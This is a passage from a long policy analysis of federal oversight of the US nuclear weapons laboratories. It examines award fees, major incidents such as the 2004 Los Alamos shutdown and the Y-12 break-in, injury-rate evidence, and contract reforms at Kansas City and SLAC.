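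The score also began to affect how long a contractor stayed. The Department of Energy announced in 2007 that Livermore's contract would run for seven years and that the company could earn up to 13 more through good performance. For fiscal 2008, NNSA (2008) gave the Los Alamos company a one-year extension and $41.5 million of the $51.3 million it had at risk. But the agency did not always enforce the conditions for an extension. ExchangeMonitor's *GAO Raises Questions About Award Term Exceptions for LANL, LLNL Contractors* (2014) reported criticism that NNSA had done itself a "tremendous disservice" by extending both contracts when the companies had not met the requirements.

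When it announced the Livermore award, the Department of Energy predicted that the higher fees and possible contract extensions would provide "powerful motivation for immediate and ongoing performance improvement". In the company's first year, NNSA rated it "Unsatisfactory" and paid it 49.5 percent of its at-risk fee. The university had earned 92 percent of its much smaller fee the year before. These results give no sign of immediate improvement, though management did not necessarily get worse, because NNSA may have judged the new company more strictly.

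The laboratories had to pay the higher fees from their own budgets. At Livermore the increase was about $35 million in 2011, roughly half of what the National Research Council committee thought the change of contractor cost the laboratory each year. The laboratory's director put the total cost at $130 million. Pension contributions and other new costs made up the rest, and the site office said savings elsewhere on pensions had largely compensated the government.

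By 2015 the available fee was $63.4 million at Los Alamos (3.17 percent of its budget from the department), $45.9 million at Livermore (3.83 percent) and $28.1 million at Sandia (1.56 percent), according to Glauthier and colleagues. The average for the laboratories was 1.76 percent. Glauthier and colleagues called these amounts "award fee", but the Sandia figure seems to include fixed fee. A split of $18.3 million fixed and $9.8 million at risk can be calculated from Jacobson (2014), *In Sandia Extension, NNSA Ups Available Fixed Fee*, and adds up to the same $28.1 million. About two-thirds of Sandia's fee therefore did not depend on its score.

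### Why a fee might invite control

An official who withholds a contractor's money has to justify the decision, and that is easier to do with a missed deadline than with an impression that the science has become dull. Officials therefore have reason to set targets they can check, and laboratory managers to concentrate on meeting them. Glauthier and colleagues called the result "box checking". They also thought a large fee made contractors look interested only in profit, which led officials to stop treating them as partners.

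The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom analysed the problem of targets more generally in *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (1991). They modelled someone who divides their effort between a task the employer can measure and one it cannot. In the model, the best reward for the measured task is proportional to *v* − *d* × *u*, where *v* is the value of a little more effort on the measured task, *u* is the value of a little more effort on the unmeasured one, and *d* is how much unmeasured effort each unit of measured effort displaces.

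For example, if an hour of documented safety checks is worth $100, an hour of unmeasured research is worth $150, and each extra hour of checks displaces 0.8 hours of research, the formula gives 100 − 0.8 × 150, or −$20. The employer should pay no bonus for the checks, even though they are useful. Where a bonus is justified, it should be smaller if the measure is noisy or the worker dislikes risk.

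Los Alamos came close to this case in fiscal 2008. Its contractor could earn $1.43 million for security, and NNSA tied all but $30,000 of that to compliance milestones such as issuing plans, publishing policies and maintaining equipment on time. An NNSA security official told GAO that complying with the department's requirements did not ensure that the security program worked. The year before, the contractor had earned nearly 90 percent of its $2.7 million security fee even though a worker had taken classified information out of the laboratory. NNSA punished the company for that breach by withholding 65 percent of a separate fee for leadership.

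Officials can avoid this problem by judging performance as a whole instead of counting milestones, as they do with the leadership fee. Much of the 2025 evaluation of Los Alamos works this way. But *Evolving the Nuclear Security Enterprise* (Barela, Ho and colleagues, 2022) reported complaints from contractors and many federal staff that evaluations were too subjective and gave too much weight to the latest incident. Feedback from field offices during the year sometimes did not match the final score. A manager who cannot predict what will affect the score may well treat every official's wish as a requirement.

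Broad judgments may also be too generous. In fiscal 2025 the contractor at Savannah River, a nuclear materials site, earned about $13 million, or roughly 40 percent, of the $32 million that NNSA had tied to clearly defined milestones, according to Nuclear Security & Deterrence Monitor. The other contractors' overall scores were all close to 90 percent. One site with a troubled construction project is weak evidence, but it suggests that NNSA must choose between milestones that distort the work and broad judgments that barely affect the fee.

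If Holmström and Milgrom are right, award fees should do least harm where officials can measure most of what they want. The panels made a similar distinction. Glauthier and colleagues thought incentive fees might suit some production work but not research, and Barela and colleagues wanted to keep award fees for complex construction projects. Los Alamos is a hard case because it now makes plutonium cores as well as doing research.

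### Is the fee to blame?

The Augustine-Mies panel found that the fee structure and the approach to contracting had eroded relations at the weapons laboratories by inviting detailed oversight. Glauthier and colleagues endorsed this finding, but their endorsement is not independent confirmation because Augustine sat on both bodies.

The commissioners' main example of an alternative was the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, where NASA had replaced an incentive fee with a fixed one in about 2009. People at the laboratory said this had reduced the bureaucracy of the yearly fee decision. NASA could still reward good work with more research money and punish bad work with less. But this evidence is the opinion of the laboratory's own staff, and one of the commissioners, Charles Elachi, was its director at the time. NASA also still had 31 overseers there several years after the change.

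NNSA would find it harder to use NASA's main incentive, punishing a laboratory by sending its work elsewhere, because it depends on a single laboratory for some vital work. In 2008 GAO described one building at Los Alamos as the only place in the country for plutonium research, development and manufacturing.

The fullest case for fixed fees came from inside NNSA. In 2022 its Enhanced Mission Delivery Initiative, a team of senior officials and procurement staff, conducted more than 250 interviews across the weapons sites. In their report on the initiative, Barela and colleagues reported that the award fee did not motivate most of the workforce or the most senior laboratory leaders. Interviewees also thought it damaged relations with federal staff and weakened the sense of working in the public interest.

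The team recommended a plan to end award fees. It also recommended contracts with a five-year base period and five-year extensions for good performance. Contracts with one- or two-year extensions led people to expect a new competition, which took up leaders' attention for about two years. When a contract went to a new contractor, between 70 and 120 employees at each site had to leave or reapply for their jobs, and people just below them in rank were turning down promotions to avoid that risk.

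This complaint is more persuasive from federal officials than from a contractor, because they were recommending that their own agency give up a means of control. But there is some tension in their account, since it is unclear how a fee that motivates hardly anyone can distort what people do. The team's answer seems to be that the fee motivates the parent companies' boards, and that laboratory leaders and boards come to care about scoring well. This is plausible, because the fee goes to the companies and not to the scientists. If so, the damage should appear mainly in decisions made by boards and laboratory leaders.

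Some scientists and former managers feared that larger fees would lead managers to neglect science. The National Research Council committee repeatedly asked for specific examples, received none, and found no such damage. NNSA's managers also said that the fee did not significantly motivate them. Typically no more than 10 percent of the performance fee depended on the quality of science and engineering, which limited both the reward for good science and the temptation to manipulate its assessment. However, the committee warned that a higher fee, or criteria that discouraged experiments, could cause harm later.

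More importantly, the committee found that many of the most serious problems were common to all three weapons laboratories, including Sandia, whose fee had hardly changed since 1993. It concluded that the new contracts at Los Alamos and Livermore had not caused these problems. The 2015 commission's figures support this. As a share of budget, Sandia's fee was less than half of Livermore's and below the average for all the laboratories, but each of the three weapons laboratories had 81 to 86 federal overseers on site and bad relations with NNSA. If large award fees were a main cause of close control, Sandia should have had noticeably less of it.

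The National Academies found in 2020 that relations at the weapons laboratories had since improved, although NNSA had adopted few of the Augustine-Mies panel's recommendations on contracts. The award fee probably adds paperwork and some resentment. But abolishing it alone is unlikely to remove many inspections or approvals, since most come from directives, laws and budget rules that would still apply.

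### What the government gets for its money

Higher fees seem to attract bidders. NNSA's acquisition office told Barela and colleagues that the award-fee structure had dramatically increased the number of companies competing, which the team considered its only benefit. Four groups bid for the Los Alamos contract when NNSA reopened it to competition in 2017, according to GAO. The effect was limited across the department, where about half of spending on management and operating contracts in fiscal 2015 went to contracts awarded without competition or after a single offer, as Nuclear Security & Deterrence Monitor reported from a GAO study.

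A company may also reasonably ask for more than a token fee. Contractors use the fee to cover costs the government will not reimburse, such as scholarships and some salaries, and to compensate for the risks they take. Jacobson reports that when NNSA officials talked of lowering fees in 2014, industry officials replied that the agency would have to reduce the companies' risk too. That year Lockheed Martin, which ran Sandia, agreed to a contract extension with a fixed fee of $25 million and only $2.8 million that depended on performance. An industry official asked how NNSA could now "bring the hammer down" on a contractor that would get its money however it performed.

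Withholding an award fee can cost a contractor far more than a fine. For 2014, NNSA paid the Los Alamos contractor only $6.25 million of a possible $63 million after what it called a "First Degree" performance failure, according to *Nuclear Contractor's Award Fee Slashed by 90 Percent*, an article by the watchdog group POGO. The maximum civil penalty for violating the department's 2007 security order at Los Alamos was $100,000 a day for each violation, so a single violation would have had to last more than 18 months to cost the company as much as the lost fee. A government that can only fine its contractor small sums or dismiss it will probably tolerate a lot of bad management, because replacing the operator of a weapons laboratory is so disruptive.

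But the government can impose a large penalty without a yearly score. The $63 million matches the 2015 commission's figure for Los Alamos, which probably included fixed fee, as Sandia's did. If so, NNSA must have withheld some of the fixed fee too. A contract could guarantee the fee in ordinary years and let the government take most of it back after a serious failure, without grading 34 objectives every year.

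Glauthier and colleagues instead proposed, in Recommendation 6, a fixed fee at competitive rates and a wider range of rewards and penalties. They thought the best reward was more freedom, and that the department should respond to negligence by withdrawing some of a laboratory's authority or adding milestones until the laboratory improved. Officials would then be using closer control as their main punishment, and would need the discipline to lift it afterwards.

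The argument that fees make parent organisations accountable is weaker. The fee gets the boards' attention, but leaders at all but one of NNSA's sites told Barela and colleagues that the parent companies provided no substantive or lasting benefit. A fee also cannot give a parent expertise it lacks. The National Academies panel found that one parent's methods worked very well at a production plant but much less well at a laboratory, because the company had no substantial research laboratories of its own.

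### Fee terms since 2023

By October 2022, NNSA head Jill Hruby had read that year's recommendations but had not decided whether to adopt them, according to *NNSA report calls for reform of management and ops contracts* (Leone, 2022). All three weapons laboratories still had award-fee contracts in fiscal 2025. NNSA's *Performance Evaluation Report* (2025) for Sandia describes the award-fee contract as the type the agency has with its management and operating partners.

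At Los Alamos, NNSA has moved part of the way towards a fixed fee. Excluding work for outside customers, the fixed share of the fee rose from 30 percent in 2008 to 44 percent in 2024, and the amount at risk fell from $51.3 million to $27.8 million. Livermore's contractor had far more at risk in fiscal 2025. It earned about $46.6 million of a possible $51.1 million, according to *What NNSA's FY 2025 Performance Evaluation Report Tells Us*, an analysis by the local campaign group Tri-Valley CAREs. NNSA's *FY 2026 Performance Evaluation and Measurement Plan* keeps the award fee at Livermore, and the agency revised the plan to add targets for the second half of the year.

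Extensions have become longer in practice. The 2018 Los Alamos contract had a five-year base period and five one-year options. NNSA exercised all five options together, citing performance and price, so Triad will stay until October 2028, according to GovConWire's *NNSA Extends Triad National Security's Los Alamos Lab O&M Contract Period*. NNSA's *Lawrence Livermore National Security, LLC Performance Evaluation Report* (2025) explains that the agency agreed to an extension at Livermore without competition, partly to hold its contract competitions every other year and attract more bidders. How long a contractor stays can therefore depend on the agency's procurement calendar as well as the contractor's performance scores.

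## Did contractors' failures justify the tighter control?

NNSA had good reason to withhold most of the Los Alamos contractor's fee for 2014. The laboratory had sent a wrongly packed drum of radioactive waste to an underground repository, where the drum burst. Because of incidents like this, many watchdogs and members of Congress doubt that federal officials are the main problem. On their account, which might be called the failure explanation, the government tightened its control, as any owner would, because contractors lost secrets, hurt people and overspent.

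The 2015 commission leaned towards seeing the tighter control as an overreaction. The Department of Energy owns its nuclear sites and also writes and enforces most of their safety rules. The law on the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board describes the Secretary of Energy as both "operator and regulator". Congress and the press blame the department for an accident at any of its sites, and the department can show that it has acted by issuing a rule. Glauthier and colleagues wrote that the department often reacts to a violation at one site by changing what it expects of all the others.

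If contractors' failures explain the tighter control, it would appear mainly at sites where a contractor failed, and it would address what went wrong. Control would also spread to sites without the problem if officials were overreacting, sometimes before anyone had established the facts. A single incident can provide evidence for both explanations.

### Five incidents

The Rocky Flats plant near Denver made plutonium parts for warheads and had a history of plutonium fires and radioactive leaks. In June 1989, FBI and Environmental Protection Agency agents raided it, looking for evidence of environmental crimes. Its former contractor, Rockwell, pleaded guilty in 1992 and paid an $18.5 million fine. The Secretary of Energy sent inspection teams, known as Tiger Teams, to sites across the country, including science laboratories that made no weapons.

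The National Academies traced the weapons laboratories' preoccupation with compliance to the early 1990s, when investigators examined all the department's laboratories intensively and in public. In 2020 their panel thought the weapons sites were still recovering. The panel also noted that in the early 1990s the Cold War had just ended and people were asking what the sites were for, so the raid was probably not the only cause of the preoccupation.

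The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board issued many recommendations in its early years but has averaged fewer than 1.5 a year since 1995. By 2015 the Secretary of Energy had accepted all of them, three with conditions. Laboratories that do no defense work saw the board as a constant source of strict rules, although it has no authority over them. Glauthier and colleagues suspected that the department's overreaction to the board's findings was more to blame than the board itself.

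**The espionage case, 1999.** A congressional committee reported in 1999 that China had stolen American nuclear weapons designs, and investigators suspected Wen Ho Lee, a scientist at Los Alamos. Congress passed the law creating NNSA that October, two months before prosecutors charged Lee. He pleaded guilty in September 2000 to one of 59 counts, for mishandling classified information, and the government never charged him with passing secrets to China. But he had copied secret weapons codes onto portable tapes, so the laboratory had a serious security problem even if no one there was spying.

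Congress created NNSA partly to rein in the department. A presidential advisory board led by former senator Warren Rudman had blamed the department's bureaucracy for the poor security and wanted the weapons program to be more independent of it. The law let the new agency set its own policies, which became an additional set of requirements for the weapons laboratories.

**The Los Alamos shutdown, 2004.** In July 2004 the director of Los Alamos stopped all work there except work he designated as critical. In the preceding weeks, a laser had partly blinded a student who was not wearing the required eye protection, and staff had reported two classified computer disks missing. Laboratory officials said employees in both cases had ignored procedures and then tried to cover up what happened. GAO's *Stand-Down Of Los Alamos National Laboratory* (2005) also records a rise in reportable safety, security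 and environmental incidents, from 81 in fiscal 2002 to 98 in the year to June 2004.

The director, who worked for the contractor, imposed the shutdown himself. He consulted federal officials first, and they helped decide when work could restart. Together they sorted the laboratory's work into 384 activities. Most of the 341 low-risk activities, such as administration and unclassified computing, stopped for about a month. Most of the riskiest work restarted between October and the following February. Review teams found more than 3,400 safety and security concerns, and the laboratory had to fix 430 of them before the affected work could resume.

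Los Alamos put the cost of the shutdown at $121 million. NNSA calculated an upper limit of $370 million by assuming that each unit did nothing until all of its work had resumed. GAO accepted neither figure as accurate, because the laboratory had not recorded how people spent their time. Nearly all the important programs had caught up by the end of fiscal 2005.

The Secretary of Energy also halted the use of classified disks and portable drives throughout the department, according to *LANL Prepares to Reopen* (2004), by the campaign group Concerned Citizens for Nuclear Safety. In January 2005 the department concluded that the two missing disks had never existed. Staff had entered bar codes in the inventory for disks that nobody had made.

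Such poor records were a real failing at a laboratory that had recently held more than 80,000 pieces of classified portable media. Los Alamos had begun reducing that number before the shutdown, and by March 2005 it had 20,000, kept in 20 central vaults run by security specialists. This was a sensible remedy for Los Alamos, but other sites had stopped work over a loss that never happened. The remedy also did not end the breaches at Los Alamos. A contract worker removed classified information in 2006, the latest in almost a decade of prominent security incidents at the laboratory, according to GAO.

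In July 2012 three peace activists, one of them an 82-year-old nun, cut through the fences at the Y-12 weapons plant in Tennessee and reached the building that stores highly enriched uranium. According to the Stanley Center, a policy organisation, independent reviewers appointed by the Secretary of Energy blamed deficiencies in management, culture and organisation. One reviewer, Norman Augustine, saw little reason why a well-armed group could not have followed the activists in. The break-in was especially damaging to the reformers' case because it happened while NNSA was trying out lighter oversight.

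The department's later security reviews at other sites included the three-month inspection at Idaho, which found no problem the laboratory's own staff had missed.

A waste drum from Los Alamos burst in February 2014 at the Waste Isolation Pilot Plant, a repository in southern New Mexico. Workers at Los Alamos had mixed nitrate salts with a wheat-based cat litter, which can react with them and heat up. The release slightly contaminated about 20 people and closed the repository for nearly three years. The department's investigators traced it mainly to the contractor's failure to understand and apply its waste permit and other required controls, but they also criticised the federal offices that should have noticed the failure.

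The department estimated in its recovery plan that reopening would cost about $242 million, not including a new ventilation system. It also agreed to fund about $74 million of projects in New Mexico to settle the state's claims. It acted against the contractor that had failed by cutting its fee and moving the cleanup of old waste at Los Alamos to a different federal office, which later hired another contractor.

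### What the incidents have in common

Contractors' mistakes contributed to all five episodes, though in 1999 and 2004 officials acted on suspicions that turned out to be partly wrong. In several cases people broke existing rules on eye protection, classified material or packing waste. Better enforcement might have prevented these failures, but adding another rule probably would not have.

After Rocky Flats, the missing disks and Y-12, the department also acted at sites that had not failed. Other sites may have the same weakness, so a quick check of them is prudent. The response becomes a problem when the check takes three months or the new rule stays in force for decades. However, these are the famous cases, and the department presumably handled many lesser failures without changing anything elsewhere.

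A list that NNSA compiled in 2019 with its contractors' help suggests that the government had some choice about how to respond to contractors' failures. The National Academies reported that the list contained 91 burdensome requirements, including 33 on security and 14 on safety. The department and NNSA had created 72 percent of the requirements, and the rest came from Congress, other agencies and the contracts' reporting terms.

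### Penalties and the high-risk list

The watchdog group POGO rejected the 2015 commission's diagnosis. POGO's *Energy Lab Commission Appeals for More Trust, Less Oversight* points out that the three weapons laboratories accounted for two-thirds of the financial penalties imposed on all the department's laboratories over the previous twenty years. Livermore alone was fined more than $81 million. Sandia had repeatedly broken the law by using federal money to lobby the government, and a senator had asked the commission's co-chair about 76 reported thefts at Los Alamos that year.

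The weapons laboratories' size does not fully explain their large share of the penalties. The 2015 fee figures imply that they received about $5 billion, or 43 percent, of the department's spending on laboratories. If that share was typical of the twenty years, they drew about 2.7 times as much in penalties per dollar of spending as the other laboratories.

Penalties are an imperfect measure of bad management, though. A few large cases can dominate the total, and inspectors who look harder find more violations. The law also changed during the period. Until 2005 it exempted several nonprofit operators, including the University of California, from paying civil penalties for breaking nuclear safety rules. POGO did not compare the thefts at Los Alamos with those at other sites of its size, so the number 76 is weak evidence by itself. Sandia's lobbying is stronger evidence, because the laboratory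 broke the law to influence its own overseers, which gave them good reason to distrust it.

POGO also objected to the commission's wish to make "maximum use" of local assessments, arguing that GAO and the Inspector General had repeatedly exposed waste and fraud that local site offices had not. This is a good reason to keep outside auditors, even if that means some duplication.

In 1990, GAO put the department's contract management on its High Risk List, which names the federal activities most vulnerable to waste, fraud and mismanagement. GAO cited the department's record of inadequate management and oversight of contractors, on whom the department spent most of its budget. GAO removed the Office of Science from the list in 2009 because the office had made progress. In 2013, it narrowed the listing to major contracts and projects, according to GAO's *Department of Energy's Contract and Project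 Management*.

NNSA and the department's cleanup office were still on the list in July 2026. GAO said that month that it had been reporting inadequate oversight of the management and operating contractors for over 30 years. GAO's *Nuclear Security Enterprise* (2026) found that cost overruns on NNSA's major construction projects had grown from $2.1 billion in 2023 to $4.8 billion in June 2025, and that the projects' combined delays had grown from 9 years to 30.

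GAO's criticism is mainly of the department, although people often cite the listing as proof that contractors need closer control. An agency can approve thousands of transactions and still fail to notice that a building will cost twice the estimate. The DOE Office of Inspector General (2025) found that NNSA had not set any key performance indicators for a safety reporting system it was buying. It also noted that the department's workforce had shrunk by more than 3,500 during 2025. GAO's findings support more competent supervision of large projects, but they give little support to checking every conference trip.

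### Did more safety rules reduce injuries?

Glauthier and colleagues compared injury rates at the weapons laboratories and the Kansas City components plant with those in American manufacturing and construction from 2002 to 2013. They concluded from a chart of these rates that the department's growing number of safety requirements since the early 2000s "did not lead to significant decreases in safety incidents".

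The usual safety measure is recordable injuries and illnesses, roughly those that need more than first aid, per 200,000 hours worked, which is about what 100 full-time employees work in a year. In 2005 the department and its contractors recorded 2,063 cases in 261.6 million hours, a rate of 1.6.

The commissioners' conclusion looks too strong when compared with other official figures. The injury rates for the department come from the Department of Energy's *DOE and Contractor Injury and Illness Experience by Year by Quarter* (2006) and the DOE Office of Science's *Injury Rate Reduction Performance* (2005), and those for private industry come from the Bureau of Labor Statistics (2014).

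| Group | Earlier rate | Later rate | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Department and all its contractors | 2.5 (2000) | 1.6 (2005) | −36% |
| The department's research operations | 2.5 (2001) | 1.7 (2005) | −32% |
| Office of Science laboratories | 2.72 (fiscal 2002) | 1.61 (fiscal 2004) | −41% |
| All private industry | 5.0 (2003) | 3.3 (2013) | −34% |

The department's injury rate fell about as much in five years as private industry's did in ten, during the period when the commissioners thought the rules were multiplying. However, the department's rate had already dropped to 1.8 by 2003, and a 2002 change in the national rules for recording injuries may account for some of that drop. Between 2003 and 2005 the department's rate fell by about 11 percent, only slightly more than private industry's 8 percent. None of these figures separates out the weapons laboratories, so the commissioners could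 still be right about those laboratories.

The figures don't show that the rules worked, either. The department issued its main worker-safety regulation in 2006, after this fall in injuries. The Office of Science had also set its laboratories injury-rate targets of 1.10 for fiscal 2005 and 0.65 for fiscal 2007, and compared each laboratory with large private research firms. Managers may meet such targets by preventing injuries or by discouraging people from reporting them.

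Kansas City is also a doubtful benchmark. It makes non-nuclear parts and has followed commercial standards for much of its work. But the contractor at Pantex, a Texas plant that assembles and dismantles nuclear warheads under far stricter rules, reported a rate of only 0.26 in fiscal 2013, so good safety records are evidently possible under either system.

### What injury rates leave out

A more serious objection is that injury rates measure the wrong thing. Most recordable injuries are falls, strains and cuts, but many of the department's strictest rules exist to prevent a plutonium fire, an accidental nuclear chain reaction or the theft of a weapon design. In a speech posted by the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (2010), the speaker warned against measuring safety by injury and illness rates alone, citing disasters such as the gas leak at Bhopal and the explosion at the Texas City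 refinery.

The five incidents barely affect this measure. Nobody was injured in the Y-12 break-in or the phantom-disk incident. The student's eye injury added at most one to the 2,238 cases that the department and its contractors recorded in 2004.

Disasters are too rare for counting them to help much in judging whether strict rules work. Suppose the laboratories would average one disaster per decade without such rules and half as many with them. If disasters occur independently, the chance of a decade without one is about 37 percent without the rules and 61 percent with them, so ten years without a disaster would not show whether the rules had worked. Officials have to rely on engineering analysis and near misses instead, and reasonable people will disagree about how much caution is enough.

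### Who pays when a contractor is careless

The government paid nearly all the costs of the 2004 shutdown at Los Alamos, whereas an ordinary company that has to close its factory for months bears the cost itself. NNSA ruled that these costs were allowable under the contract, and GAO thought this reasonable because the contract provided for such shutdowns and NNSA had taken part in the decisions. NNSA disputed only $14.3 million, between 4 and 12 percent of the total, depending on whose estimate is used.

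The government also indemnifies its contractors for nuclear accidents under the Price-Anderson Act, even if their negligence caused the damage. In 2016 Rockwell and Dow, which had run Rocky Flats, settled a lawsuit by the plant's neighbors for $375 million, and the indemnity covered it. Few companies would run a plutonium plant without such protection, but it removes much of the financial reason to be careful.

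The government also reimburses the cost of precautions, so a contractor doesn't save money by skimping on them. But it can still lose fee if a precaution delays its work. Suppose a precaution costs $2 million and reduces the chance of a $370 million shutdown by one percentage point. That reduction is worth $3.7 million to the government, so the government should want the precaution. A contractor that would bear 4 percent of the loss gains only about $150,000 from it. If the precaution also delays a milestone worth $500,000 in fee, the contractor does better by leaving it out.

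Contractors do have other reasons to be careful. Managers do not want their colleagues hurt, parent organisations have reputations to protect, and the University of California lost sole control of Los Alamos after the security incidents there. The government can also make failure more expensive, as it did in 2014, but it has sometimes done the reverse. In 2005 GAO criticised NNSA for planning to let the next Los Alamos contractor earn an extra year on its contract with a score of 85 percent, when Sandia's contractor needed 90.

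Even if the government and its contractors trusted each other completely, someone other than the contractor would have to check for dangers that would mostly harm the government and the public. The commissioners emphasize broken trust and give this problem too little weight. It is a good argument for independent inspection of plutonium work and classified networks, but it has little bearing on payroll rules or travel.

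### Hazard as a rival explanation

The weapons laboratories have had more rules, overseers, penalties and notorious failures than the science laboratories. Dangerous and secret work alone could produce all of these differences, since it gives people more ways to fail and officials more reason to watch. The comparison therefore doesn't establish that close control causes failure, or that failure causes close control.

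A fair test would compare laboratories with similar hazards. About a quarter of the buildings and other structures at both Livermore and Argonne are nuclear or radiological, and Livermore had more than twice as many federal overseers on site. But Livermore also had 175 of these structures to Argonne's 49, and it designs nuclear weapons, so the two are not a close match. Sandia had almost as many overseers as Livermore but hardly any nuclear structures. Nuclear hazard therefore does not explain Sandia's number of overseers, though secrecy and a larger budget may.

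The Office of Science's history is more useful, because its mission stayed much the same. Its injury rate fell sharply after 2002, GAO took it off the High Risk List in 2009, and by 2015 two of its laboratories got on much better with their overseers than they had ten years earlier. This roughly fits the explanation that contractors' failures led to tighter control, since performance improved before relations did. But these laboratories still had to follow the 2012 conference rules, which had nothing to do with any failure of theirs.

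On balance, contractors' failures and the nature of the work justify closer supervision of the weapons laboratories than of the others, but not much of the form that supervision took or its spread to laboratories with no comparable record. ExchangeMonitor reported that Mies put part of the blame on "unclear accountability for risk". Officials who are unsure who will be held responsible for an accident have good reason to ask for another approval.

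The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which regulates civilian nuclear plants, requires whatever is necessary for adequate protection regardless of cost. Any rule that goes beyond that must offer a significant enough safety benefit and pass a cost-benefit test. Glauthier and colleagues thought the department could learn from this approach, and some earlier studies had proposed putting NNSA's sites under the commission's authority. An outside regulator would not have to defend its own management after an accident, though NNSA would still need to supervise contractors whose costs it pays.

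## Which attempts to loosen control have worked?

The Kansas City Plant, a factory that makes non-nuclear parts for nuclear weapons, is the clearest case of a contractor that regained authority and kept it. In a pilot that began in 2006, NNSA cut the requirements on the plant's contractor from about 160 to about 70, and federal overseers from 55 to 38. The contractor could follow outside standards instead of the department's rules for much of its work. In 2020 the National Academies panel that tracked reform at NNSA noted that the plant had done this for more than a decade, "apparently with success".

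This was possible because Kansas City makes non-nuclear parts. Most accidents at such a plant are the kind that happen in any factory, and industry has already written standards for preventing them. An official who accepts one of these standards at Kansas City can point to many companies that rely on it, which an official overseeing a plutonium laboratory could not do.

The number of overseers fell by less than a third, although the number of requirements fell by more than half. The 38 remaining overseers were almost as many as Oak Ridge had in 2014, although Oak Ridge is a much larger science laboratory.

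NNSA had not adopted the model anywhere else by 2020. Hazard is a good reason to keep it out of the plutonium buildings at Los Alamos, but does not explain why it spread so little, since hardly any of Sandia's structures are nuclear and every weapons laboratory has offices, workshops and a payroll. The 2015 commission wanted to apply the test to each activity, which would have let parts of Los Alamos work like Kansas City. This is harder to administer than a site-wide rule, because people in neighbouring buildings would follow different rules and someone would have to decide where the boundary lay. The proposal also excluded classified activities, which make up much of the work at a weapons laboratory.

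### Two reforms that did not survive

In the 1990s the department planned to transfer safety regulation at its sites to outside agencies, but new leaders dropped the plan. A lasting transfer would presumably have needed an act of Congress, since the law treats the Secretary as the regulator.

The plan might not have given the contractors more freedom, because an outside regulator gets no credit for good research. Some laboratories already blamed the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board for strict rules.

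The Mission First initiative, which was meant to lighten oversight within NNSA, stalled after the break-in at the Y-12 weapons plant in July 2012, and NNSA cancelled it in March 2013. The break-in exposed bad security at one production plant, which had little bearing on whether a laboratory elsewhere should need permission to place a subcontract. But officials could hardly keep arguing for less inspection while Congress was asking how three peace activists had reached the uranium store.

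Kansas City's arrangement survived the same 2012 break-in at Y-12. It had already been running for six years, so NNSA would have had to dismantle a working system rather than halt a new one. The plant's work also made a similar incident there hard to imagine.

### What became of the 2015 recommendations

The Secretary of Energy Advisory Board replied first, in January 2016. In *Task Force comments on the Final Report of the Commission* (2016), its task force supported local decisions about conferences but complained that the commissioners had set no timetable. It also wanted them to name the office responsible for each recommendation. It warned that without direct intervention by the Secretary, "bureaucratic interests greatly delay" even good proposals.

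The department published its formal response the next month. *Moniz lays out steps to fix ‘broken’ relationship with labs* (Marshall, 2016) reports that the department supported many of the recommendations in general terms. It had already returned most decisions about conferences to the laboratories, and it now told the applied energy offices to adopt the Office of Science's planning process. It also announced pilots, including one that gave local officials more say over collaborations with companies, and promised reviews and workshops on other matters. Cohon told Congress that he was encouraged but "the jury is still out".

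The department did not follow the commission's advice to separate research from contract administration at NETL, the federally run laboratory. It planned instead to merge NETL's internal research with the research it funded elsewhere. Federal employees still ran the laboratory in 2026.

The commissioners also wanted a standing body to track whether their recommendations were carried out. The advisory board thought the department's three under secretaries should form it, but they would have been checking their own work. The laboratory directors, who had the most to gain from reform, were wary of an independent body because it might interfere with their dealings with Congress. The department offered Congress an annual report on its successes and continuing problems in overseeing the laboratories.

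The Secretary invited Glauthier (2016) to assess progress a year after the commission's report, and he wrote that he was pleased. It was still early to judge, and the Secretary who had made the promises left office two months later.

Some recommendations that lasted needed only one body to act. The White House budget office rewrote its own instructions, which largely fixed the problems that section 301(d) had caused with temporary budgets. Congress exempted the weapons laboratories from charging overhead on their discretionary research money, so more of it could pay for research. The National Academies panel called this "a very helpful step", though as of 2020 Congress had not made it permanent. Recommendations that needed hundreds of officials to require fewer approvals and show more trust made slower progress.

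### The SLAC contract

The department also began two experiments in 2016, according to Physics Today's *Can a trusting relationship between DOE and its labs be restored*. It relaxed about half a dozen of the most burdensome requirements at Fermilab and signed a radically new contract at SLAC, which Stanford University has run since 1962.

The new contract came from a working group the Secretary set up in 2015 to propose a fundamentally new arrangement. A team from Stanford, SLAC and the department spent ten months reviewing 223 departmental orders line by line, according to Physics Today. William Madia, who oversaw the laboratory for Stanford, said the old contract had three clauses on buying American goods and two conflicting clauses on the fee. Officials had added provisions every year, and nobody had reviewed the whole document. SLAC's contract had only 41 directives in 2015, so most of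 the 223 orders had probably never bound the laboratory.

The DOE Office of Inspector General's *Office of Science Contract Reform Efforts at SLAC National Accelerator Laboratory* (2020) reports that the reforms let SLAC use Stanford's salary structure and yearly pay rises. The laboratory no longer had to repeat the job-market studies Stanford already did to set its own salaries. The federal site office stopped reviewing subcontracts worth between $5 million and $25 million. SLAC also no longer had to justify awarding a contract under $250,000 without competition, although its staff still had to check that the price was reasonable.

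The auditors found no sign that the changes had increased risk. They tested 18 subcontracts that the department had not been required to review and found no problems. This is modest evidence, because the auditors did not choose the 18 at random, and even a clean random sample of that size would be compatible with problems in up to about 15 percent of such subcontracts. The auditors also called most of the changes administrative, such as removing clauses that had never applied to SLAC, and concluded that federal oversight had not materially changed.

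The audit looked for harm and did not measure the benefits. In its 2019 self-assessment, SLAC called the pilot very successful. Barela and colleagues, who included a procurement official from the Office of Science, reported in 2022 that the new contract had made hiring more flexible. They also reported the office's view that most of the value had come from the process of rewriting the contract, which took a year and involved ten to twelve working groups. By the end, federal and laboratory staff agreed on what the contract required. If the office is right, another laboratory would gain much less from copying SLAC's text.

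The new terms outlasted the three-year pilot. SLAC's *Conformed Prime Contract DE-AC02-76SF00515* (September 2024) still contained a clause headed "Revolutionary" contract. But the model did not spread far. The National Academies panel heard that department staff had resisted using it at other laboratories, and that NNSA had made only incremental changes in its next laboratory contract.

### Better relations and more approvals at NNSA

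At the weapons laboratories, relations with federal officials improved more clearly than the laboratories' authority did. In 2014 the Augustine-Mies panel complained about the growing power of contracting officers. The National Academies' *Report 4 on Tracking and Assessing Governance and Management Reform* (2020) concluded that this problem had gone away. People at Los Alamos still described delays, but these came mainly from understaffing and inexperience during a change of contractor.

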